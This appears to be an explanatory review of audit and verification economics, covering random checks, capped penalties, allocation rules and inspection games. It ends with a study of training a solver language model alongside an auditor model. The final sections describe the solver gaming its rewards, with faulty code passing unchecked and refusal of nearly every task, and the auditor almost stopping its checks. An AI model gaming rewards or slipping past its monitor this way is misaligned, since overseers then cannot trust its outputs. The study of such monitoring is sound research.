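| Wealth reported | Tribute | Chance of a check | Tribute if a check confirms the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0% | – |

No village gains by lying. A village with 3 keeps 0.8 if it is honest. If it claims to have 2, it has an 80% chance of keeping 1, and if it claims to have 1, it has a 40% chance of keeping 2, so either lie also averages 0.8. A village with 2 averages 0.4 whether it is honest or claims to have 1.

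The brigands collect 1.45 per village on average and spend 0.35 on checks, which leaves 1.10. Without random checks, they can make at most 1.00, either by asking every village for 1 and checking none, or by asking for 2 and plundering every village that claims it can't pay.

Border and Sobel proved that the chance of a check falls as reported wealth rises, and that the principal never needs to check the highest report. They also proved that an efficient scheme without random checks is always a debt contract, in which everyone who can afford a fixed sum pays it and everyone else pays all they have. In their model, payments that vary more finely, such as an income tax that rises smoothly with income, require random checks.

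The rule checks the lowest reports most, whereas the IRS audits the highest earners most often. Border and Sobel point out that the checks fall on people who claim to be poor, some of whom would be lying if there were no checks. They add that a tax agency can sort people by occupation or address before it applies the rule. A surgeon who reports $60,000 might then face more scrutiny than a decorator who reports the same amount.

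### Rewards for honesty

In the brigands' scheme, a village that truthfully reports 2 gets its whole tribute back if the brigands check, so honest villages with a wealth of 2 hope for a check. Border and Sobel found that, in an efficient scheme, an honest agent is at least as well off after a check as without one.

The refund works because liars never receive it. In the example with incomes of 10 and 2, suppose the principal wants only 1 from each low earner. Without a refund, a low earner always pays 1. A high earner who claims to be a low earner keeps 9 if not checked, so *p* has to be at least 5/9, or 56%, to deter the lie. Now suppose the principal asks each low earner for 2 and returns all of it if a check confirms the report. With *p* = 1/2, a low earner still pays 1 on average. But a high earner who lies now keeps only 8 if not checked, so *p* = 1/2 is just enough to deter the lie.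 The refund lets the principal check 50% of low reports instead of 56% without taking more from anyone on average.

In Border and Sobel's model, the principal would do better by offering a huge reward with a tiny probability. In the village example, the brigands could check only 1% of the reports of 2 and, if the report was true, return the tribute and add a prize of 47.5. They would make about 1.12 per village instead of 1.10. With larger and rarer prizes, they could get as close as they liked to 1.125, but no scheme would reach it. Border and Sobel ruled out such prizes because nobody would believe them and because the principal has only what it collects from the agents.

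Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) found that the principal should reward honest reports when agents are risk averse, as it should when they are risk neutral. Risk aversion mainly changes the size of the reward. A refund makes honest agents' payments uncertain, and risk-averse agents must be better off on average to accept that uncertainty.

Suppose again that a high earner has 10 and owes 6, that a low earner has 2 and owes about 1, and that both value money by its square root. A check costs 1. The low earner is equally satisfied in every row of this table, and *p* is always just high enough to deter lies:

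| Low earner keeps without a check | Low earner keeps after a check | Chance of a check | Low earner keeps on average, plus cost of checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 33.3% | 1.3333 |
| 0.96 | 1.08 | 33.2% | 1.3327 |
| 0.81 | 1.46 | 32.6% | 1.3468 |

A small refund lowers the principal's total cost, and a large one raises it. A small refund exposes the low earner to little risk, while a liar bears the full increase in the up-front payment. As the refund grows, the low earner needs more and more compensation for the risk, and the principal soon pays more in compensation than it saves on checks. Even with the best refund, the gain here is tiny, though it would be larger if checks cost more.

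Some of Border and Sobel's other results also depend on risk neutrality. They could not show that, when agents are risk averse, the chance of a check always falls as reported income rises.

Refunds also require trust, because a brigand who has paid for a raid and found a village's grain has little reason to hand it back. Border and Sobel proved that if the principal takes everything after a check, whether or not the report was true, random checks have no advantage over fixed ones. In the example, the brigands' income would fall back to 1.00. Border and Sobel suggest that brigands might solve this by swearing an oath to a vengeful god or by setting up a bureaucracy that has to follow the rules.

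### Why ordinary loans aren't random

Banks don't normally choose at random which bankruptcies to investigate, and they don't reward bankrupt borrowers for reporting honestly. One possible reason is that the gains from doing so are small. Boyd and Smith (1993), in *How Good are Standard Debt Contracts?*, put realistic values into a model of costly verification and found that restricting everyone to standard debt made them only very slightly worse off. If contracts with random checks are even a little harder to write or run, standard debt may be the better choice.

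Random rules are also very difficult to enforce, as Pollrich (2017) notes in *Mediated audits*. If a lender promises to check 30% of low reports and doesn't check a particular one, the borrower can't tell whether the lender kept the promise. A rule that the lender checks every default is easier to enforce, since a single unchecked default proves that the lender broke it. Stefan Krasa and Anne Villamil, among others, have argued that non-random checks can be best when the lender can't commit to an audit rule in advance.

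Duncan and Nolan (2017), in *Disputes, Debt and Equity*, give a different reason, which holds even when the lender can commit. They argue that audits are sometimes wrong, and that the fear of a wrongful penalty is enough to make ordinary debt the better contract again.

In the two-income example, suppose that one in ten checks on honest low earners wrongly shows that they lied. With no extra penalty, the principal checks half of the low reports, and the mistakes cost the low earners nothing because they had already handed over their whole income of 2. With an extra penalty of *F* = 392, the principal checks 1% of low reports, but one in every thousand honest low earners loses 392 despite earning only 2. The average loss is only 0.39, but a risk-averse borrower might refuse to sign, as with wrongful fines.

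Such a borrower prefers a smaller penalty, and with a smaller penalty the lender must check more often to deter the same lies. Duncan and Nolan prove that when the borrower badly needs insurance against low income, the lender should check the low reports every time, which the smaller penalty alone would not explain.

One reason is that each increase in the chance of a check lets the lender reduce the penalty a little further, and this is still worth doing when the chance is close to 100%. Another is that honest borrowers get relief through checks. A borrower who has had a bad year looks the same as a liar until the lender checks, so the lender can't be generous to unchecked low reports. In an earlier version of the same paper, Duncan and Nolan (2014) point out that with random checks fewer borrowers suffer a mistake, but fewer also have their bad luck confirmed, and the second effect is larger.

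A borrower with a higher income needs insurance less, so the value of a check no longer justifies its cost and the risk of a mistake. The lender therefore checks every report below some level and none above it, and a borrower whose report isn't checked repays a fixed sum. In the 2014 version, when mistakes are rare, a borrower whose low report is overturned should pay what the loan contract promised with no extra penalty, which is the opposite of Becker's conclusion.

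Honest borrowers want smaller penalties only when audits can be wrong. If the law caps the penalty but audits are always right, the largest legal penalty is still the best one, as with Polinsky and Shavell's fines. Random checks also still cost less than fixed ones, as in the two-income example where *F* is zero and *p* is 1/2.

The best contract therefore depends on how accurate the audits are. In Duncan and Nolan's simulations, accurate audits lead to contracts that resemble shares, with large penalties and few checks, while less accurate audits lead to debt. They also report that the simulated debt contracts produce roughly realistic interest rates, default rates and levels of borrowing. This supports their argument only indirectly, since other theories of debt may fit those figures as well. The argument also assumes that borrowers dislike risk, and for this they rely on a study of American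 small-business owners that found moderate risk aversion.

The experts in the 2% example are always right, which is the case where the theory favours random checks and heavy penalties. That assumption would be optimistic for real reviewers.

### What changes when the relationship lasts

All of these contracts cover a single report. In practice, a bank may lend to the same firm for years, and a tax agency deals with most people for their whole working lives. Someone caught lying can then lose the benefits of future dealings as well as the current one.

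Suppose the high earner in the two-income example expects to keep another *V* over the coming years, and that being caught ends the relationship. An honest high earner gets 4 + *V*. A liar gets 8 + *V* with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise nothing. Honesty pays as long as

$$4 + V \ge (1-p)(8+V), \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge \frac{4}{8+V}$$

so *V* does the same work as the extra penalty *F*. If half of the agent's years are good ones and the agent keeps 4 in each, the average is 2 a year, or 40 over twenty years. The principal then has to check only 8% of low reports instead of 50%. An agent who owns nothing today can still face this penalty, because it consists of income that the agent hasn't received yet.

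The threat is strongest if the principal holds back the agent's income for as long as possible. Monnet and Quintin (2005), in *Optimal contracts in a dynamic costly state verification model*, studied an agent who runs a risky project for a principal over many periods, with random checks. They showed that in one optimal contract, the principal at any point either takes all the revenue or promises never to take any again, so the agent's expected income rises over time. Once the principal has given up its claim, the agent has no reason to lie about the revenue, and the principal has no reason to check it.

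## What if penalties are capped and no money changes hands?

A government choosing a town for a new hospital wants to put it where it will do the most good, but every town wants the hospital and has reason to exaggerate its need. The government can't easily charge for the hospital, because asking poor towns to pay would defeat the purpose. The worst it can do to a town that lies is build elsewhere. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, worked out how a principal should choose in this situation, which also arises with research grants, jobs at a fixed salary and new projects inside a firm.

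### Why a cap puts a floor under audits

Suppose a candidate who honestly admits to a low value wins the prize with probability *a*, and one who claims a high value wins with probability *b*. The principal checks a winning claim with probability *p*. Let *L* be what a caught liar loses, measured in prizes. If *L* = 1, the liar loses only the prize. If *L* = 3, the liar also pays a fine worth two prizes, and if *L* = 0.75, the liar keeps a quarter of the prize. A false claim is worth *b*(1 − *pL*) on average, so honesty pays as long as

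$$a \ge b(1-pL), \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge \frac{1-a/b}{L}$$

This is Becker's condition again, with a gain of *b* − *a* and a fine of *bL*. If *L* can grow without limit, *p* can fall towards zero. If the liar can lose only the prize, *p* must be at least 1 − *a*/*b*. When *a* is 15% and *b* is 60%, the principal has to check 75% of winning claims.

To check fewer, the principal has to bring *a* and *b* closer together. With *a* at 30%, checking half of the winning claims is enough, but candidates with low values now win twice as often. A principal who can't raise the penalty therefore has to audit more or rely less on what candidates report. (Group normalisation also caps the penalty in GRPO, by a different route.)

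### The favoured town

Suppose three towns, A, B and C, want the hospital. Its value in each town is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 10, and only the town knows that value. The government can pay 1.8 for a study that reveals a town's true value. A town's net value is its value minus the cost of the study.

Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that the best rule favours one town in advance, say A, and sets a threshold for the others. If neither B nor C reports a net value above the threshold, A gets the hospital and the government checks nobody. Otherwise the government checks whichever of the three towns reported the highest net value, and that town gets the hospital if its report was true. In this example the best threshold is 4.2, so B or C has to report more than 6 to trigger a check.

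| A's value | B's value | C's value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 5 | 3 | A wins without a check |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | A wins without a check |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | The government checks B, and B wins |
| 9 | 8 | 3 | The government checks A, and A wins |

No town can gain by lying, whatever the others report, so the towns don't need to guess what their rivals will do. If B is worth 5 and claims 9, it can win only after a check, which would expose the lie. If B is worth 8, understating its value can only lower its chances. A's report makes no difference unless B or C reports more than 6, and in that case A can win only after a check.

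The threshold is the point at which the government is indifferent between giving A the hospital unseen and holding a contest. Giving it to A unseen is worth 5 on average. Suppose the best rival has a net value of 4.2. There is a 40% chance that A is worth more than 6, in which case A's net value averages 6.2. Otherwise the rival wins, so a contest is worth 0.4 × 6.2 + 0.6 × 4.2 = 5. In general, if *F* is the cumulative distribution of the favoured agent's value and *c* is the cost of checking that agent, the threshold is *t*\* − *c*, where *t*\* solves

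$$\int_0^{t^*} F(\tau)\,d\tau = c$$

Here *F*(*τ*) = *τ*/10, so *t*\*²/20 = 1.8 and *t*\* = 6.

| Rule | Chance of a check | Average value, minus cost of checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a town at random | 0% | 5.00 |
| Always check the highest report | 100% | 5.70 |
| Favour A, with a threshold of 0 | 97% | 5.76 |
| Favour A, with a threshold of 4.2 | 64% | 6.02 |
| Free information | – | 7.50 |

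The government saves on checks but makes some bad choices. In 14% of cases, A gets the hospital without a check although another town would have made better use of it. Overall, A gets the hospital 48% of the time and the other two towns 26% each.

The audit rate has a minimum here too. When town A is worth less than 6, it still wins 36% of the time, so *a* is 36% for A. If A reports 8, it wins 64% of the time, and the government checks 1 − 0.36/0.64 = 44% of those wins. For B and C, *a* is zero, so the government has to check all their wins.

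If the cost of checking differs between towns, the government should favour the one with the highest *t*\* − *c*. With costs of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.8, *t*\* − *c* is 1.8, 3.2 and 4.2, so the town that is hardest to check becomes the favourite. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that this gives every agent a reason to make itself harder to check. An agent is also more likely to be the favourite if its value is higher on average or less uncertain. The favourite may still rarely win. In one of their examples, it gets the prize only slightly more than 1% of the time, because its rival nearly always beats the threshold.

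Ben-Porath and colleagues also added a limited fine to the model, assuming all agents value the prize equally. If the fine is worth *f* prizes, the government needs to make each check with probability only 1/(1 + *f*), and the threshold changes as if checks cost *c*/(1 + *f*).

| Fine, on top of losing the prize | Threshold | Chance of a check | Average value, minus cost of checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
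| None | 4.2 | 64% | 6.02 |
| 1 prize | 3.3 | 41% | 6.68 |
| 9 prizes | 1.7 | 10% | 7.32 |

A larger fine therefore reduces the number of checks needed and lets the government hold a contest more often, so the hospital goes to a better town.

These results assume that a check always reveals the truth. The favoured-agent rule is still nearly optimal when checks are slightly noisy, and when checks are pure noise the principal should give the prize to whoever has the highest average value. Ben-Porath and colleagues left the cases in between open. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies agents who report their own scores on a task, and also finds the problem much harder when verification is noisy.

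### Checking only the claims that matter

The government in this example ignores A's report unless it could change the result. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2020) found a similar rule for a group that has to accept or reject a proposal, such as a company's board considering an investment. Each member casts a plain vote for or against, or makes a specific claim about how good or bad the investment would be. A plain vote counts as a fixed number, and a specific claim counts for its size minus the cost of checking it. The principal accepts the proposal if the total is positive, and checks a claim only if a plain vote from the same member would have changed the decision.

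Suppose a vote counts as 2 or −2 and a check costs 1. One member claims that the investment is worth 6, which counts as 5 after subtracting the cost of the check. If the other two vote against, the total is 1 and the proposal passes. With a plain vote in favor, the total would have been −2 and the proposal would have failed, so the principal checks the claim. If the other two are split, the proposal passes with either the claim or a plain vote in favor, so the principal doesn't check.

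Treating all weak supporters alike also means fewer checks. Members with the smallest chance of getting their way are the most tempted to lie, and the principal must check everyone else's claims often enough to deter them. If a single type of member were worst off, raising that type's chances would hardly affect the decisions but would reduce the checks needed on every other claim. Erlanson and Kleiner conclude that the best rule always groups some of the weakest claims together.

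### When a caught winner keeps part of the prize

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, studied a principal who always learns the winner's true value, at no cost, after awarding the prize, but can take back only part of it. For example, a college can withdraw the rest of a scholarship from a weak student, but the student keeps what has already been paid.

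For example, three aid organisations might apply for a grant, each with a private value between 0 and 10. If the winner has lied, the agency recovers 75% of the grant. Giving the grant to the highest claim fails because weak organisations gain by exaggerating. An organisation worth 1 would win only 1% of the time if everyone were honest, but by claiming 10 it would almost certainly win and keep a quarter of the grant. The stronger organisations then have to exaggerate too, so everyone claims 10 and the agency in effect chooses at random.

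With *L* = 0.75 and a check on every winner, the condition above becomes *a* ≥ *b*/4, so the weakest applicant has to win at least a quarter as often as the strongest. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk found that the best way to meet this condition depends on the number of applicants.

When there are many applicants, the agency should use a shortlist, and in this example three applicants are enough. Everyone who reports a value above 6.67 goes on the shortlist, and everyone else has a 7% chance of being added. The agency then draws the winner at random from the shortlist, or from all the applicants if the list is empty. An applicant above 6.67 wins two-thirds of the time, and one below it wins one-sixth of the time. An applicant below 6.67 who lies also wins two-thirds of the time but keeps only a quarter of the grant, so lying gives the same expected share, one-sixth, as reporting honestly.

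With only two applicants, the agency should accept any report between 4.44 and 7.78 and choose the higher one, breaking ties at random. Everyone above 7.78 reports 7.78 and everyone below 4.44 reports 4.44, so the agency can tell applicants apart in the middle of the range but not within either of these groups.

| Applicants | Average value of the winner, free information | Average value of the winner, 75% penalty |
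| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.67 | 6.50 |
| 3 | 7.50 | 6.67 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 6.67 |
| 1,000 | 9.99 | 6.67 |

Once there are three applicants, adding more doesn't help. As the number grows, an honest weak applicant's chance of winning shrinks, so the agency has to cut the strongest applicants' chances in proportion. A third of the winners always come from below the bar. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk suggest that the rule resembles some real hiring practices, such as throwing away a random pile of applications before choosing among the remaining ones that meet the bar.

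A harsher penalty raises the winner's average value. With enough applicants, that average is 5.56 if a liar loses 36% of the prize, 6.67 if the loss is 75%, and 8.33 if it is 96%.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk note that the share a liar loses can also represent an expected penalty, when the principal doesn't always discover the truth. If the agency can recover at most 75% of a grant and checks only half of the winners, a liar loses 37.5% on average, and the winner's average value falls to 5.58. If the agency checks one winner in ten, the average is 5.10, barely better than the 5.00 from choosing at random. Becker's principal would raise the fine to make up for checking less often, but this agency already recovers the most it can.

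Yunan Li's *Mechanism design with costly verification and limited punishment* (2020) combines limited penalties with checks that cost money. Li's rule has two thresholds. If every report is below the lower one, the principal chooses at random and inspects nobody. The principal also treats everyone above the upper threshold alike. Li found that this grouping at the top disappears when there are few agents, and that with many agents the two thresholds meet and the rule becomes a shortlist, as in Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model.

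### A fixed number of auditors

In all of these models, the principal can check as many agents as it likes, but many agencies can't hire more auditors when suspicious claims arrive. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, studied a principal who can check only *k* out of *n* agents, at no extra cost. The prize is divisible, as when a regulator hands out free carbon permits. Each firm wants as many permits as possible, while the regulator wants to give each firm the number it needs.

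In the best scheme, the regulator sets a cutoff for each firm. A firm that asks for less than its cutoff gets the cutoff amount without an audit. A firm that asks for more enters a pool for random audits, where larger requests are more likely to be audited. An audited firm gets everything it asked for if its claim was true, and nothing if it wasn't. A firm in the pool that isn't audited gets less than it asked for, so honest firms in the pool hope for an audit, like the villages in Border and Sobel's scheme.

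The rule leaves a liar indifferent between all possible lies. If one lie were better than the rest, the regulator would be wasting auditors on the others. Since a liar can always take the cutoff amount safely, every larger claim has to be worth the same amount on average. If *z* is what the firm would get without an audit, the chance of an audit is

$$p = 1 - \frac{\text{cutoff}}{z}$$

which is the floor for *L* = 1, with the cutoff in place of *a* and *z* in place of *b*.

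Brzustowski and Erlanson worked out an example with two firms and one audit, using one measure of the loss from giving a firm the wrong number of permits. If each firm's need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 permits, the cutoff is about 16. A request that would get 20 permits without an audit has a 20% chance of being audited, and one that would get 32 has a 50% chance.

The regulator reduces the reward for lying by cutting the allocations of unaudited firms, so its few auditors can deter more of it. This hurts honest firms that need many permits but aren't audited. Brzustowski and Erlanson also show that, as the number of firms grows, the problem becomes the same as one in which the principal pays for each check.

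### Audit rates for benefit claims

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, studied claims for different amounts of money, such as welfare benefits, where the agency can impose a penalty at least as large as the payment. Suppose people can qualify for 100, 300 or 500, depending on circumstances that only they know. If the agency wants a lie to be worth no more than *u*, it has to audit a claim *k* with probability

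$$p_k = \frac{\text{pay}(k) - u}{\text{pen}(k)}$$

where pay(*k*) is the payment and pen(*k*) is the penalty for a false claim. To make everyone honest, *u* has to be no more than 100, which is what the poorest-paid group gets by telling the truth.

| Penalty for a false claim | Audit rate for claims of 300 | Audit rate for claims of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The payment | 67% | 80% |
| The payment plus 100 | 50% | 67% |
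| Five times the payment | 13% | 16% |
| Ten times the payment | 7% | 8% |

Das and colleagues give real examples of such penalties. Virginia makes drivers who evade a toll pay it plus a fee of up to $100, and China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illegal turnover.

The rates in the table have to be slightly higher in practice, because Das and colleagues assume that people who are indifferent between lying and telling the truth will do whatever is worst for the agency. People therefore lie at the rate in the table but not at any higher rate. There may be no exact best rate, because the agency can always save a little more by lowering its rate toward the one in the table, so Das and colleagues give a fast algorithm that gets as close to the best result as the agency likes.

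Complete honesty isn't always worth the audits it requires. With a penalty of the payment plus 100, the agency could let *u* rise to just under 300. It would then audit almost no claims of 300 and only about a third of the claims of 500. Everyone who qualifies for 100 would lie, but no one else would. The algorithm compares options like these using the cost of an audit and the number of people in each group.

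In this model, which has no wrongful penalties, neither larger penalties nor cheaper audits ever make the principal worse off. Das and colleagues also found that the agency gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before it sets its audit rates. This result assumes, among other things, a population so large that no single person's claim affects the rates.

### Audits when the agents come back

All of these rules require the principal to know how the agents' values are distributed. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) drops this requirement. In each of *T* rounds, a planner gives one resource, such as time on a shared computer in a non-profit organisation, to one of the same *K* agents. The planner can audit a winner afterwards but can't take the resource back or charge a fine. It doesn't know how much each agent typically values the resource,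 and it can't simply learn this from past reports, because agents may have distorted them.

If the planner audits each winner with the same fixed probability, fewer audits mean more bad allocations. Dai and colleagues' mechanism does much better by adapting its audits to what has happened so far and using later rounds to punish lies. To set these punishments, the planner has to estimate how often each agent would win if everyone were honest. Agents can flag estimates that look biased, and Dai and colleagues prove that doing so is in the agents' own interest.

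With *K* agents and *T* rounds, the total value lost to bad allocations is at most a constant times *K*², regardless of *T*. The expected number of audits is at most a constant times *K*³ log *T*. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million doubles the limit on audits, so the limit per round falls by a factor of 500. With many agents, *K*³ can still be large, and the reduction in audits appears only over a long run.

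The audit rate can fall this far because a liar also stands to lose future gains, as in a long lending relationship. *L* in the condition at the start therefore grows with the number of rounds ahead. This depends on the same agents returning, caring about the future and drawing their values from distributions that don't change. An applicant who appears only once can lose at most one prize, so the floor of 1 − *a*/*b* applies again.

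## What makes the checkers check?

Every rule so far assumes that the principal carries out the audits it announces, even though those audits find no cheating if they keep everyone honest. In the example with incomes of 10 and 2, a high earner owes 6, a low earner owes 2, and a promise to check half of the low-income claims is just enough to keep high earners honest. If a check costs 1, the principal saves money by breaking its promise and checking nobody, and high earners who foresee this will claim low incomes.

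Checking nobody doesn't last either. If half of the agents are high earners and every high earner lies, half of the claims of low income are false. Checking a false claim recovers the 8 that the liar kept, so a check brings in 4 on average. The principal will then check every claim, and nobody will lie.

### The inspection game

Economists call this an inspection game. No fixed course of action works for either side. In the game's mixed equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably, and each side's behaviour leaves the other indifferent between its options.

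High earners are still indifferent when *p* is 1/2. If a share *μ* of the low claims is false, a check recovers 8*μ* on average and costs 1, so the principal is indifferent when *μ* is 1/8. Out of 100 agents, 50 really have low incomes, so about 7 of the other 50 must be lying for *μ* to be 1/8.

| Per 100 agents | Principal can commit | Principal can't commit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a check on a low claim | 50% | 50% |
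| High earners who lie | 0 | 7.1 |
| Checks | 25 | 28.6 |
| Revenue, minus cost of checks | 375 | 371.4 |

The loss is small because the liars who are caught pay enough to make up for those who aren't, but it grows with the price of a check. If a check costs 5, the principal never gains by checking once the claims are made, because a check recovers only 4 on average even when every high earner lies. All the high earners therefore lie, and the principal collects 200. With a binding promise to check half of the low claims, it would have 275 left after paying for the checks.

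Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, argued that economists had looked too narrowly at the individual taxpayer's decision and should treat tax evasion as an interactive system. *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor* (1983) adds people who are honest whatever the incentives, and finds that the number of such people doesn't affect overall compliance. In the example, if only 25 of the 50 high earners would ever consider lying, each of them lies twice as often and there are still about 7 liars. If there were fewer than 7 potential liars, they would all lie and the principal would check nobody, because the checks would recover less than they cost.

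The effect of a larger penalty depends on whether the principal collects it. With an extra penalty of 32, the principal needs to check only 10% of low claims to leave high earners indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If the penalty is a fine that the principal keeps, catching a liar is worth 40, so checks are worthwhile when only one low claim in 40 is false, and the number of liars falls from 7.1 to 1.3. If the penalty brings the principal nothing, as with a prison term, catching a liar is still worth 8 and there are still 7.1 liars, so the heavier penalty reduces only the number of checks.

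Political scientists call this result the paradox of penalties. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, heavier punishment did lead inspectors to check less, but offenders also responded to it more than the theory predicts.

### Giving the principal a reason to check

A contract can be written so that checking is still worthwhile once the reports are in, as in an ordinary loan. In the earlier example, the borrower promises to repay 4.42 and the lender investigates anyone who fails to pay. The lender then knows only that the borrower earned less than 4.42, which means 2.21 on average, so it will investigate at a cost of 1 even without having promised to. If bankrupt borrowers first handed over everything they had, the lender would have nothing left to find and no reason to investigate. Krasa and Villamil's case for non-random checks concerns lenders like this one, who decide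 afterwards whether to pay for enforcement.

Fahad Khalil's 1997 article *Auditing without Commitment* studied a principal who buys goods from a firm that alone knows its costs. Under the best contract, the firm sometimes makes false claims, because the principal would never audit if every claim were true. The contract also requires a firm that claims high costs to produce more than the efficient amount, because a larger order gives the principal more to recover from an audit.

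The principal can also hand the checking to a separately paid inspector, who doesn't weigh each check against the principal's costs. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this can restore commitment but makes collusion possible. In the two-income example, a high earner caught lying would pay up to 8 for the inspector's silence, so the inspector's reward for reporting the lie has to be more than 8.

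### Training a solver and an auditor together

In AI training, the inspector can be a second model. Agarwal and colleagues train a language model that answers questions, the solver, alongside another, the auditor, that decides whether to send an answer to a more expensive procedure that settles whether it is good. Reinforcement learning shapes both models, so the amount of checking depends on the auditor's rewards. Neither model has to reason about those rewards, since Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive to do something if training makes it do that more often.

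In the basic version, the solver receives a reward *r*<sub>A</sub> for a good answer and also for a bad one that nobody audits. It receives a lower reward *r*<sub>M</sub> for a bad answer that an audit exposes. Bad answers carry an extra benefit Ω as well, which stands for the tendency of ordinary training to favour answers that are persuasive but wrong. If the auditor audits with probability *p*, good answers pay at least as well as bad ones when

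$$p\,(r_A - r_M) \ge \Omega$$

which is Becker's condition again. The auditor earns *r*<sub>catch</sub> for exposing a bad answer, loses *r*<sub>fp</sub> for challenging a good one and pays *r*<sub>audit</sub> each time. If a share *a* of the answers is good, an audit earns on average

$$(1-a)\,r_{\text{catch}} - a\,r_{\text{fp}} - r_{\text{audit}}$$

Both models are indifferent when

$$a^* = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}, \qquad p^* = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}$$

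The solver's rewards appear only in the formula for the audit rate, and the auditor's rewards only in the formula for the share of good answers. With a reward of 1 for a catch, a cost of 0.2 per audit and a loss of 0.6 for a false alarm, the share of good answers is 0.8/1.6, or 50%, whatever the solver's penalty. If Ω is 0.6, the gap between the solver's two rewards has this effect:

| Gap between the solver's rewards | Audit rate | Good answers | Bad answers that nobody audits |
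| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| 6 | 10% | 50% | 45% |

Tripling the gap doesn't improve the solver's answers, and it lets more bad ones through. To get better answers in this model, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. Doubling the reward for a catch raises the share of good answers to 69%, and removing the loss for false alarms raises it to 80%.

If a solver that tries to answer well is still wrong 10% of the time, and the final verdict is wrong for 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, the audit rate in the first row has to rise from 30% to 47%. The auditor could also earn rewards from these mistakes alone, because 18% of a well-behaved solver's answers would receive a bad verdict if audited, half of them wrongly. With a reward above about 3.8 for each bad verdict, the auditor would challenge every answer. The solver would behave well, but the developer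 would have to pay for all those audits.

### Rewards that change during training

The balance point is also hard to reach. If all the answers are good and nobody audits, the solver gains 0.6 from a bad answer, so training makes bad answers more common. The auditor then gains 0.8 from each audit and starts to audit. With a gap of 2, the solver now loses 1.4 from a bad answer, so it goes back to good ones. Each audit then lowers the auditor's payoff by 0.8, so the auditor stops auditing. Training can repeat this cycle without ever settling.

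Agarwal and colleagues use the fact that models change gradually. A developer who keeps adjusting the rewards can, in principle, hold the pair near the state with good answers and few audits, even though no fixed rewards would keep it there.

They tested this on Python problems, using Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, as both solver and auditor. The solver writes a program or declines to answer. The auditor writes a one-line test meant to make a faulty program fail, or declines. The benchmark's own tests then determine whether the program was correct. The principal's value is 1 for a correct program that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a faulty one that it catches, 0.1 if the solver declines, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a faulty program that goes uncaught.

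Training ran for 80 rounds. In each round, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, the solver trained for 75 steps and the auditor for another 75, and the controller measured the result on separate problems. It kept a running average of each set's results, with more weight on recent rounds. It chose the next set by Thompson sampling, drawing a random score around each average, with a wider spread for sets it had tried less often, and taking the highest. This let it keep exploring while favouring sets that had worked.

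Three comparison runs had no controller. In one, the solver trained alone for the same number of steps. The other two trained both models under fixed rewards, either simple scores of 0 and 1 or the default set from which the controller's other options were built. The measure is the share of all outputs that were faulty programs, on problems held back from training:

| Training | Faulty programs |
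| --- | --- |
| None | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, scores of 0 and 1 | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |

This is 52% lower than the best of the comparison runs. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of recent contest problems, the rate was 56.75%, compared with 84% for the run with scores of 0 and 1. Part of the improvement came from the trained solver declining to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to attempt the held-out problems it had declined, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of all the problems, so most of the problems it declined were ones it would have failed.

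But a solver can also lower its rate of faulty programs by declining more often. In a further test, the solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for declining, and it ended up declining 97.5% of the time. Only 1% of its outputs were faulty programs, far below the 28.6% in the table, but only 1.5% were correct. Group normalisation may have contributed, because on hard problems it can make a small reward count as much as a large one. If seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth declines, the scores are seven zeros and 0.1. After normalisation, the advantage of declining is 2.47, the same as a correct program with a reward of 1 would get in its place.

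The run with fixed default rewards failed in the way the theory warns about. Partway through, the auditor was declining to challenge 99.7% of answers, and faulty programs passed unnoticed. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor with less to gain from checking. That can't be the full explanation, since about 60% of the solver's outputs on the held-out problems were still faulty at the end. The default rewards also took 2 points from the auditor for an unusable test and gave it only 1 for catching a fault, which may have been enough to discourage challenges.

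It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. Over 80 rounds it used each of the eight sets between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value all lay between 0.26 and 0.28. Changing the rewards at random might have worked just as well, but no comparison run did this. Each variant ran only once, so luck may account for some of the differences.

On LiveCodeBench, the trained pair scored lower on the principal's own scale than the untrained model because it declined so often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the change in difficulty. The scale also penalises caution, since a faulty program that the auditor catches scores 0.5 and declining scores only 0.1. A solver that always guesses therefore outscores one that declines if the auditor catches more than 73% of the faulty guesses.

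More importantly for expert review, the benchmark's tests determined whether each answer was correct at almost no cost. The experiments show what happens when the auditor's reward for checking is too small, but not how to train a pair of models when the final verdict is expensive. For that case, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every answer that the auditor flags, plus a small random share of the rest. Neither model is told which unflagged answers the judge will see, and both can be penalized when the auditor misses a wrong answer.

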